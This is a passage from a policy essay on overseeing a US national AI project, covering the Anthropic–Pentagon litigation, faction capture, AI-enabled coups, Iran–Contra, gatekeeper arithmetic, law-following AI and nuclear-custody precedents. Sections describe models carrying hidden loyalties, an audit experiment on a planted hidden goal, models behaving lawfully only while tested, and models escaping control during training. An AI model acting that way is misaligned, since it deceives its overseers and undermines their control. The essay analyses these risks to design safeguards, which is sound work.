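Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent.

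A majority of the court's active judges must vote for a rehearing, and appeals courts grant very few. Morse expects this request to succeed because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a small sample. The full court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20.

A rehearing wouldn't immediately let Anthropic back in. It would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do on April 8.

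In California, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order on April 2. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused that appeal until the Washington case ends. The government will then have 21 days to file a motion on what should happen next, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. But Lin's final judgment replaced the preliminary order in August, and to overturn that judgment the government would need a new appeal, which was due within 60 days, by about October 26. The Clearinghouse's summary, last revised on October 19, mentions only the April appeal, so anyone relying on the judgment would need to check the docket for a later one.

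### Disputes that nobody can bring

Federal judges hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court order could remedy. Anthropic had standing because the designations threatened its business. If it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, it would have had no injury to sue over. OpenAI and Google accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes," and neither they nor the Pentagon has much reason to ask a judge what it permits.

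Outsiders would struggle to sue in place of the oversight bodies. If an agency illegally used a lab's model to monitor Americans, the people affected might be unable to prove they were monitored. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who challenged a surveillance program because they could not show that it would intercept their communications. They had little chance of showing this, since the program was secret. In 1974 the Court dismissed a taxpayer's suit to see the CIA's accounts, and it accepted that perhaps nobody could bring such a case. Individual members of Congress generally can't sue over a program just because they voted against it.

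Congress can create new legal rights, but it can't remove the need for a concrete injury. A losing bidder can still protest an award, though its complaint will be about the competition and probably not about whether the winning model is safe. An employee who knows a lab lied to get paid can also sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act. But the Justice Department can ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and fraud is hard to prove if the agency knew the truth and paid anyway.

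Outsiders can also file briefs in someone else's case. The D.C. Circuit listed 15 such briefs for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon, and Anthropic still lost. In California, Tech Justice Law (2026) and other rights groups supported neither side, complaining that both "act as though emerging technologies are beyond the reach of the law." They could make that argument to a judge only because Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in court.

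### Secret evidence

The government can also keep evidence out of a case through the state secrets privilege. The head of the department must personally consider the material and formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security, sometimes without reading the material. If the case can't continue without the secret, the judge dismisses it.

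In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), three widows sued over a military aircraft crash and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, which the justices had not looked at. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

The privilege can also decide a contract dispute. In 1991 the Navy canceled the A-12 stealth aircraft, blaming the contractors, General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, for being late. It demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the government had caused the delay by refusing to share what it knew about stealth technology. The courts could not test that defense without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court granted neither side's demand, so the companies kept the money but could not collect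 the further $1.2 billion they claimed.

That outcome favors whoever acted first. If an agency excluded a lab because of a secret test and successfully claimed the privilege over the results, the lab might stay excluded without any judge deciding whether the test was sound. In some national security cases, judges read the classified evidence without showing it to the other side's lawyers. This is better than no review, but a judge who has never trained a model may not notice a badly designed test.

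None of this affected Anthropic's case in California, where the government filed its whole record publicly. That let Congress and the public see documents they might not have seen otherwise. The November order on contractors would not prevent such filings, because it covers requests from Congress.

### Late rulings and quiet refusals

Both courts moved quickly by legal standards. Lin issued her preliminary order after 17 days and her final ruling after less than six months. The D.C. Circuit expedited its case and still took 200 days. During that time, Anthropic released several new models, and the Pentagon moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. A win in the D.C. Circuit would have come too late to keep that business. The A-12 dispute was settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation.

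Even if a company wins completely in court, the executive still decides what to buy. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice," and her ruling lets it end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She also noted that it could enforce Hegseth's order against contractors by quietly not hiring those that disobeyed. A company passed over this way has no order to challenge and may never learn the reason. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had skipped a required step but left the label in place while officials completed that step.

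A lawsuit can still make officials commit to a narrower position. The Justice Department conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order against contractors' unrelated business. Its lawyers also said the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors worried about losing Pentagon work could rely on those statements months before the final ruling.

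### Whether judges should stay out of military purchasing

The D.C. Circuit made the case for restraint when it refused to suspend the exclusion in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI technology during an active conflict, MeriTalk reported. Judges can't run their own tests on a model, and voters can't remove them if a weapon fails. A commander who doubts a supplier may also have good reasons that are hard to prove. At the May argument, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Soldiers could die if a judge makes a mistake, while a mistake by the Pentagon would mostly cost a company money.

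One reply is that Congress wrote the definitions and provided for judicial review. If judges accept any reason an official labels as national security, the definitions do not limit officials. Lin cited the Supreme Court's statement that such concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role." She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no. Other companies may be harmed too, since trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

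Lin added that her preliminary order had been in force for five months and the government had shown no resulting harm. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the exclusion under section 4713 remained in force throughout, so those months don't show what would happen if the Pentagon had no such power.

The reply is more convincing about procedure than about technical risk. A judge may not know whether Claude would fail in combat, but can tell whether officials took the steps Congress required. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment under section 3252 to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth also sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed the milder measures the statute required him to explain. Lin could find those faults without military expertise, and correcting them would not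 have forced the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

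## Assessing whether a faction could take control of the project

Rulings and statutes limit a national AI project only if the people who run it obey them or someone else can make them obey. Faction capture begins when those people disobey, nobody can force them to comply, and the other principals can no longer monitor, correct or remove the group in control. That group might be an agency's leadership, a few officials with rare clearances, or a president and some aides, and managers at the lab could be helping it.

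### Telling capture from lawful direction

An elected president can steer the project toward aims that Congress dislikes, choose its managers and dismiss officials who disagree without capturing it. If a new president tells the Energy Department to drop a safety test and congressional committees see the order, Congress can restore the test by law, a court can hear a challenge, and voters can choose someone else. The same order would be a step toward capture if the department hid it, told Congress that the testing continued, and moved the work into a program that almost nobody knew about.

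The difference lies in what the other principals can still do, and an assessor can check that without deciding whether the policy is wise.

| Question | Good evidence that they can | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can others see what the group does? | People outside its chain of command hold the contracts, test results and records of how officials use the models | All information passes through one office |
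| Can they correct it? | Someone outside the group recently reversed a decision, and the work itself changed | Work that one body stopped resumes under another name |
| Can they remove its members? | A vote, a ruling or an expiring term would end their access to the models | People who leave office keep passwords, model weights or a loyal staff |

Recent events are better evidence than legal powers, because a power that nobody has used in years may no longer work. A classified program that a few members of Congress know about is hard to oversee, but secrecy alone doesn't mean a faction has captured it, because those members can still act.

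By early December 2026 there was no public sign that a faction had taken control of a US AI program. A court had canceled one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, and voters had changed control of Congress. The ability to see what a program is doing is the weakest of the three, partly because contractors must now tell the White House when Congress asks about their work.

### Fewer people to persuade

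Anyone who seizes power unlawfully needs many people to help or at least stand aside. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and 190 legislators got inside and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed that vote partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

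O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard an aspiring dictator's dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. Members of the army, the police and the civil service can refuse to cooperate, and they have personal reasons to do so, since a later government may prosecute them if they take part.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove the safeguard, even in an established democracy. They expect this to happen in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The people who build AI could give it hidden loyalties. A few insiders could have sole use of systems better than any human at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use them to gain power until nobody can stop them.

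A head of state is best placed to replace people with machines, because he already commands the armed forces and the bureaucracy and can present each replacement as a way to save money. The leaders of an AI lab have no army, but they control how a model is trained and can use it before anyone outside the lab knows what it can do. They could also sell the state a system that favors them but still passes the state's tests.

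A national AI project would bring these advantages close together, because the state would contribute legal authority and secrecy and the lab would contribute the technology. Distrust between the two could then be useful, because although it makes the lab harder to manage day to day, it also makes it harder for the lab's leaders and a president to conspire.

The argument is a forecast, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Its most extreme version needs machines that can replace soldiers as well as analysts, but partial replacement could matter much sooner. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that analyzes video, where 20 people with AI do work that used to take 2,000. It is much easier to find 20 people who will go along with an unlawful plan than 2,000.

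AI has also spread widely through the civilian government. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports 3,611 uses of AI in the executive branch's inventory as of April 2026, about half of them in operation or on trial. The total is a poor measure of the risk of a coup, since summarizing documents and commanding drones each count as one use. An assessor would learn more by asking which jobs carry the power to arrest, spy, pay or fire a weapon, and how many people could still refuse to do those jobs.

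### Hidden loyalties and the people who test for them

A model with a hidden loyalty favors a particular person or organization without its users' knowledge. It might leave that person out of an intelligence summary, or rank their preferred policy first whenever staff ask for options. It could look normal in most of its work.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* is mainly about who would look for such loyalties. The Commerce Department, the NSA and the agencies' own testers all belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to look for a model that secretly favors its maker or a foreign government, but much less reason to look for one that favors the president or their own agency.

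The executive branch also has considerable influence over the companies whose models it tests. It buys their products, licenses exports of the chips they use, enforces antitrust law and decides which software is secure enough for agencies. A lab that depends on these decisions may guess what the evaluator would like and train its model accordingly, even if no official asks for a biased model.

The Foundation points to Biden administration officials pressing social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them in *Murthy v. Missouri* because the plaintiffs lacked standing. The episode is evidence that officials press companies when they can, but it doesn't show that anyone has asked a lab for a hidden loyalty, and the Foundation cites no such case.

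Its remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress, either inside GAO or in a new body. That evaluator would need unusual access. In one experiment the Foundation describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only ask the model questions failed. Labs guard their weights and training data closely, and GAO would have to hire people who could interpret them.

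An evaluator under Congress could overlook a model's bias toward the congressional majority, and the president still nominates GAO's head. But the two sets of testers would at least have different blind spots. A lab might also welcome the second set, because it could truthfully tell an official who wanted a secret favor that someone outside his control would probably find it.

### The Iran–Contra affair

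The best-documented American case of officials escaping their overseers involved weapons and cash for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. In October 1984 Congress banned aid to the contras through a law known as the Boland Amendment. President Reagan told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep them alive "body and soul" anyway, and McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff.

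The *Executive Summary* by the independent counsel, the prosecutor who later investigated the affair, describes how North did it. The CIA's director, William Casey, paired him with Richard Secord, a retired general, and they and the businessman Albert Hakim set up a network of companies and Swiss bank accounts called the Enterprise. Foreign governments and wealthy Americans gave it money. In 1985 and 1986 the administration also secretly sold weapons to Iran, despite an embargo, to try to free American hostages, and North sent some of the proceeds to the contras. More than $47 million went through the Enterprise's accounts.

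Officials in the Iran-Contra affair had to get around several controls, including the written finding that a covert action requires. The encyclopedia article *Iran-Contra Affair* describes how they handled the findings.

| Control | How officials avoided it |
|---|---|
| Congress's ban on funding | They used donations, foreign money and the profits from arms sales |
| Written presidential findings | Reagan approved the first sales orally; the CIA's lawyer wrote a later finding after the fact, and McFarlane's successor, John Poindexter, destroyed it |
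| Notice to the intelligence committees | They gave none |
| Questions from Congress | They lied and destroyed records |
| Objections in the cabinet | The secretaries of state and defense opposed the arms sales, but one stood aside and the other supplied the weapons |

None of these controls exposed the operation. On October 5, 1986, Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a cargo plane full of military supplies, and the only survivor of its crew said he worked for the CIA. On November 3, a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran. The administration first denied both stories, then admitted in late November that they were true and connected, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Poindexter resigned and Reagan dismissed North on November 25, the day the attorney general announced the diversion of money.

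Punishment was slower and much less certain. The independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, charged 14 people. Juries convicted four, and seven pleaded guilty. But Congress had given North and Poindexter immunity so that they would testify at its televised hearings, and appeals courts reversed both men's convictions because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at their trials. A judge dismissed a third case because the administration refused to declassify information that the defendant needed. President George H. W. Bush pardoned two others before trial. One was former Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose lawyers had planned to call Bush as a witness. Bush had been vice president during the affair and knew about the arms sales.

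Investigators never agreed on who was responsible. The congressional committees' majority report, reprinted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), blamed "a small group of senior officials" who told neither Congress nor the secretary of state. Walsh rejected this account in the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*. He found that North's group had carried out two of Reagan's own policies with help from senior people at the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon, but he found no credible evidence that Reagan had committed a crime.

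If the committees were right, a faction escaped the control of both the president and Congress. If Walsh was right, the president set the faction's goals, and firing North removed the man who ran the operation but left the president whose policy he was carrying out. Walsh has the better evidence, since he obtained notes by senior officials that the committees never saw. Either way, Congress could not see the operation for about two years, and its funding ban did not stop the aid. The faction captured one policy, though not the government, and the operation ended within weeks of becoming public.

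Oliver North needed pilots, fundraisers, bankers and arms dealers for the Iran-Contra operation, and any of them could have talked. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that leaks by conscientious employees exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. An AI system designed to protect government secrets will not leak them to the press, so officials may prefer to use it for their most controversial work.

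AI could also make such an operation easier to reconstruct. Some of Walsh's best evidence was in handwritten notes that he did not get until 1991 and 1992, too late for most prosecutions. A computer can record every instruction and send a copy outside the agency within seconds. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government AI could send updates to congressional committees automatically, or comply with subpoenas without waiting for an official. These records would help only if nobody in the faction could edit them first. North shredded many of his papers, and Poindexter nearly managed to destroy the council's electronic mail.

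The Enterprise also worked because its money came from outside the budget. A document at the Reagan Library quotes the committees' finding that this funding violated the Constitution's rule on appropriations. A rich lab could help a faction even more, because it could supply computing power, workers and money without any donors.

### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose a faction has to get past three gatekeepers to take over a project. One official controls the model weights, another approves new uses, and an inspector can alert Congress. Any of them can stop the attempt. If each would give way with probability 0.2, and each decides independently, the chance that all three give way is

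0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or less than one in a hundred. Now add a 0.1 chance that one person controls all three and makes them give way, perhaps by threatening to dismiss them. In the other nine cases out of ten they decide independently, as before. The chance that all three fail becomes

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072

or about 0.107, which is 13 times as high. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility of shared control, so adding more gatekeepers of the same kind hardly reduces it.

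| Arrangement | Chance that all give way |
|---|---|
| Three gatekeepers, fully independent | 0.008 |
| Three, with a 0.1 chance that one person controls them all | 0.107 |
| Four, with the same chance of shared control | 0.101 |
| Ten, with the same chance of shared control | 0.100 |
| Three, with the chance of shared control cut to 0.05 | 0.058 |
| Three, with a 0.1 chance of shared control, plus a fourth whom that person can't control | 0.021 |

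One outsider adds far more protection than seven extra insiders. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever shared control is much more likely than three separate failures, provided that a single refusal is enough to stop the faction. In practice, a faction may replace a gatekeeper who refuses, so an assessor should ask what would happen after a refusal.

In the United States, the president's power to dismiss officials is the most obvious source of shared control. Less obvious sources include shared test results and a single model that several agencies use to review the project's records.

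The same arithmetic applies to replacing officials with AI. If 100 officials would each carry out an unlawful order with probability 0.95, and each decides alone, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 percent. If 100 copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, the chance is 95 percent. Real officials watch one another and fear the same boss, so their decisions aren't fully independent, and copies of a model don't always respond identically. But the difference is large enough to support Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's recommendation that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

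### Presidential control and elections

Rozenshtein worries that a president could use AI to control the executive branch, possibly without breaking any law. The theory of the unitary executive, whose logic the Supreme Court followed in *Slaughter*, holds that the president must control everyone who uses executive power. Until now this was impossible in practice, because nobody can supervise nearly three million employees. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his likely wishes, even on subjects he had never thought about. Rozenshtein sees an early version of this in 2025, when the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government.

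He lists four other ways in which AI could extend a president's power:

- A steady series of AI-driven attacks could keep emergency powers in use permanently.
- Automated surveillance could let the government punish every violation of a law, including minor ones that officials used to ignore.
- The White House could send each citizen a different political message, in unlimited numbers.
- Secret military systems could act before Congress or a court knew that there was anything to review.

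Each builds on powers that courts already accept, so a president could leave the other principals unable to see or correct the government's work without openly defying them. DiNapoli (2026) adds in a response that a model centered on the Oval Office could change how the government keeps its records, which later investigators would depend on.

Supporters of the unitary executive reply that it makes the government easier to hold to account. *The unitary executive needs a legislative counterweight*, by Bhagwat and Brownstein, explains that they base the theory on political accountability, then argues for a stronger Congress. Only the president and vice president face voters across the whole country. If one person controls the AI project, voters know whom to blame when it goes wrong, but if eight bodies share control, each can blame the other seven. This lack of clear responsibility is a real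 drawback of divided authority.

Rozenshtein says that if the argument were right, an AI copy of the president's preferences in every office would be the height of democracy. He finds this absurd and thinks that slow, independent-minded officials help protect the country from tyranny. But a committed supporter of the argument could accept the conclusion.

The dates of the Iran–Contra affair are a more convincing reply. Voters reelected Reagan in November 1984, a few weeks after the ban on aid began and long before they could know he was evading it. The Lebanese magazine published its story one day before the 1986 congressional elections, and Reagan could not run again. Bush issued his pardons in December 1992, after he had lost reelection. Voters can punish a president only for what they learn in time, so even the electoral argument depends on someone outside the president's control being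 able to find out and tell them.

### When the rivals are the problem

A body that can resist the president can also become a faction. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972, and kept secret files on politicians. Presidents could legally dismiss him, and several reportedly considered it, but none did. Congress later limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term.

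In an AI project, the equivalent might be an intelligence agency that alone understands the best model, or an expert board that nobody can replace. Civil servants who quietly ignore a lawful order because they disagree with it are also escaping control, even if their reasons are good. An assessment should therefore ask whether others can see what the gatekeepers are doing, correct them and remove them too. Independence is safest when it comes with a fixed term and a duty to explain decisions.

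### The cost of delay

Checks also take time, which the project may not always have. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI system probing the US power grid. An American system detects the probe in 30 milliseconds and finishes a counterattack within three minutes, before any human knows about it. No committee could have approved each step in that time, and requiring such approval might leave the grid undefended.

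The steps a faction needs, such as copying the model weights, dismissing an inspector or giving a few people sole access to a new system, can almost always wait a day. An official who insists that they can't gives the other principals a reason to look more closely. Rozenshtein worries that emergency measures stay in place after the emergency, which suggests that special access should expire unless someone outside the group renews it.

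An alert system can speed up warnings without giving anyone new powers. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests one modeled on a system that US agencies set up in 1959 for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a plan for responding to power grabs inside the project. She would send news of dangerous capabilities to the project's board, chosen executive officials, and internal audit and risk teams. If those executive officials were behind a power grab, they would be among the first to learn that it had been detected. At least one alert should therefore go to someone outside the executive branch.

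### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues would build the refusal of illegal orders into the AI itself. They contrast two kinds of AI agents, which are systems that do computer work as well as a human expert. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its principal and the expected penalty is small. A law-following AI also works for its principal but refuses to break the law.

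They argue that the usual penalties won't work on software. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but not an AI warden, because that law covers only a "person." The state itself may also be immune. The law should therefore keep AI agents out of sensitive government jobs unless their makers can show that they reliably follow the law.

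This would turn a danger of using identical workers into an advantage, because if one copy of a model refuses to help a faction, thousands of others probably will refuse too. But if the faction finds a way to persuade one copy, the same method may work on the rest.

The proposal's hardest problem is who decides what the law is. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't want an AI to act on eccentric legal theories, so they consider having it predict what a court would decide. The AI would have to ignore the chance that someone might bribe the judge or that the president might pardon everyone involved. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court.

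The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. A faction that controls the department's lawyers controls any model that has to accept those interpretations, but allowing a model to reject them lets software overrule an elected president. The arms sales to Iran raised this difficulty. In 1985 Weinberger, who was a lawyer, warned Reagan that the shipments were illegal, but after they became public, the Justice Department took the position that they had been lawful.

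One risk of giving judges the last word is that a single district judge might change the behavior of every government AI at once. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that three district judges, chosen at random from around the country, hear such disputes first. They also admit that testing every model for obedience to the law might slow the government down while foreign rivals move ahead. They hope a limited set of rules would prevent the worst abuses without much delay.

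Proponents of law-following AI acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced model will follow any set of rules. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the legal side of the plan is workable but doubts that developers can make obedience last. A model might appear lawful during tests and behave differently once oversight weakens. Specialists have not settled the question. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) do not report that they agreed. For now, a law-following model is best counted as an additional gatekeeper that could fail.

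The developer of a law-following AI could also have trouble winning US government contracts. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon contracts partly because Claude might refuse military requests. A law-following AI would refuse some orders by design, and it would sometimes be wrong about the law. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause seems to leave room for refusing unlawful orders, but it doesn't specify who decides which orders are unlawful. Unless Congress protects such refusals, an agency could treat them as a supply chain risk.

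A shorter list of refusals would avoid most of these disputes. A model could refuse to delete its own records, to send model weights to an unapproved location, or to write a false report to Congress. A faction would probably need at least one of these actions to stay hidden, and honest officials would almost never have a lawful reason to ask for any of them.

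## Choosing how to divide authority over the project

Even a model that refuses a few plainly illegal actions will obey many other orders, so the project's charter has to specify who may give them. There are four serious options: a single accountable manager, two bodies that must both approve critical steps, separate bodies for directing and inspecting the work, and an independent commission that answers to the legislature. The most detailed precedent is the control of nuclear weapons, where US officials argued for two decades over which part of the government should physically hold the bombs.

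### Who should hold the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the development, manufacture and custody of nuclear weapons from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a body of five civilians. The military kept the bombers and the war plans. The act did not specify who could order an attack, but The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out that the armed forces could not use weapons they did not have. Only the president could direct the AEC to hand them over.

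The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes the dispute that followed. In November 1947 the military's liaison committee told the AEC that the armed forces needed actual custody of the bombs to be ready at all times. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The stockpile was very small. In April 1947, President Truman had been shocked to learn that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

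General Kenneth Nichols gave the military's best argument in a 1948 memorandum. He wrote that authority should run "straight and clean from the Commander-in-Chief" to the units that fight, because when two masters control one function, confusion may keep each of them from acting. The Soviet blockade of Berlin that June made the point urgent, since Truman sent bombers to Europe while the bombs stayed in the United States. Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for custody of the bombs on July 21. Truman refused, and three days later he publicly called custody "the proper function of the civil authorities."

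Although the AEC had won the argument, it gradually lost control of the bombs to the military. By 1950 one storage site had 11 AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who did most of the inspection and maintenance. The AEC had no plan for running its sites without military staff. That year Truman let the military store bomb casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the AEC kept the nuclear capsules at home. In April 1951 the AEC's chairman, Gordon Dean, found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted some nuclear capsules too. He called the White House, but Truman had already decided to approve the request.

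In 1955 President Eisenhower kept the most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons, in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) even at military bases. The AEC stationed civilian custodians at the bases and on ships, but this arrangement proved impractical at sea. From the autumn of 1956, the commanding officers served as the AEC's custodians, so the AEC relied on each officer to guard the weapons against misuse by his own command.

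Eisenhower gave the military full custody of all the weapons at its sites in 1959. The AEC had less than 10 percent of the stockpile left, according to a 1961 summary of its account relayed in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. In 1966 the AEC itself proposed giving up the rest, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson agreed in February 1967.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, attributes the end of civilian custody to many small decisions with three connected causes. The Cold War made speed more important, later commissioners fought less hard than the first ones, and engineers began sealing the nuclear material inside the bombs, which made it impractical to store the parts separately. He adds that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the main concern.

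A division of authority can therefore disappear while the law that created it stays in force. An overseer can watch for this by recording each year how much of the material the second body still holds and whose employees do the work.

### Locks that needed a code

By the late 1950s the United States had placed nuclear weapons in several allied countries for allied forces to use in a war, and American custodians were supposed to control the weapons until one began. In 1958 Pentagon officials assured Congress that the nuclear parts would stay separate from the aircraft and missiles. But in 1960 NATO's commander put allied forces on alert with complete weapons loaded. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the Pentagon had a legal duty to keep informed, learned of the change only after it took effect.

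Late that year Representative Chet Holifield led a group from the committee to inspect the bases. In a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he recalled that the American role had been "just a token custody." He worried about spies, saboteurs, and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which allied officers seized the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock that only Americans could open. The AEC's laboratories quickly began work on one.

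The committee's report reached the new Kennedy administration in early 1961. It recommended locks on all the weapons in NATO Europe and accused the State and Defense departments of failing to follow the intent of the law. The Department of Defense history suggests that the report may have been the "decisive blow" that ended the Pentagon's control of the weapons soon after it had won custody. Kennedy had his own doubts, and according to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way.

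On June 6, 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes the advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Most of the bombs and longer-range missiles would get a permissive action link, an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a numerical code. The program would cost about $23 million.

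Wiesner listed four things that such locks might do, from easiest to hardest:

1. Stop one mentally disturbed person from firing a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

He expected the locks to help greatly with the first and to deter the third, and he left the legal question to others. The fourth would require a weapon that destroyed itself if someone tampered with it. He also noted that officials at any level of command could hold the code, but giving it to the American custodian beside the weapon would make control no tighter than before.

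General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the committee that a nuclear war might destroy headquarters and communications, leaving American troops with weapons they could not use. Holifield had seen a base that relied on ordinary telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. By then the committee itself thought Kennedy had gone too far and opposed locks on weapons aboard American ships and under sole American control.

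The locks prevent the use of nuclear weapons before the president authorizes it, as War on the Rocks explains, but they do not limit the president. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* likewise describes a launch procedure that concentrates authority in the presidency and takes it away from the military. A lock stops only people who don't have the code, so who has the code is as important as the lock.

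### What carries over to AI

Custody can give a body control over AI, as it once did over bombs, because nobody can run a model without its weights and enough computing power. In 1950, bomb casings were kept overseas and their nuclear capsules at home. A project could similarly store the encrypted weights at the host department's data center and give a second body the key needed to load them. Engineers would have to build this in early, before other systems came to depend on instant access. If the military relied on the model, a government body would have to hold the key, because the president's June 2026 memorandum bars vendors from being able to disable such systems.

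The comparison with bombs fails because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Inspectors can detect a stolen bomb by counting the ones that remain, but a count won't reveal a copy. Once decrypted, the copy will run on any suitable computers without a code. Wiesner's fourth problem is therefore harder for AI than it was for bombs. A custodian of weights has to control every route by which data can leave the building and record each time anyone loads or moves the weights.

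Computing power is easier to guard because a large training run needs a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Whoever controls either can stop the run within minutes. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so controlling computing power is less effective once the model exists.

Deployment rights, meaning permission to use a model for a particular purpose, most resemble the codes for nuclear weapons. But a president might never release a nuclear weapon, while officials might send a model thousands of requests an hour, too many to approve one by one. Each approval therefore has to cover a type of use by named offices, and it should expire after a set period. Otherwise the list of permitted uses will probably grow in small steps, as military custody of nuclear weapons did.

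AI can also be dangerous before anyone deploys it. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that thieves could steal a model used only internally, its developers could misuse it, or a capable model could escape control during training. Unlike a bomb in storage, a model in training can gain new abilities. The project should therefore need the second body's approval before it starts a major training run, and again before it uses the result.

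### How the four designs work

| Design | Who orders the work | Who pays | Who sees it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable manager | The manager | The manager, from one budget | The manager; others read the manager's reports | The manager or the president |
| Two approvals for critical steps | The host department | The host department | Both bodies, each with its own access | Either body, by refusing a critical step |
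| Separate director and inspector | The director | The director pays the lab; the inspector has its own budget | Both | The director; the inspector for a limited time |
| Commission answerable to the legislature | The host department | The host department; the legislature funds the commission | The commission and the committees it reports to | In the US, Congress, by law or by refusing money |

#### One accountable manager

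General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project largely this way. In an AI project, one official in the host department would sign the contract, control the budget and decide who could use the model. The lab would receive a single set of instructions and rewards, which avoids the weak incentives of common agency. If the work went badly, Congress would know which official to question.

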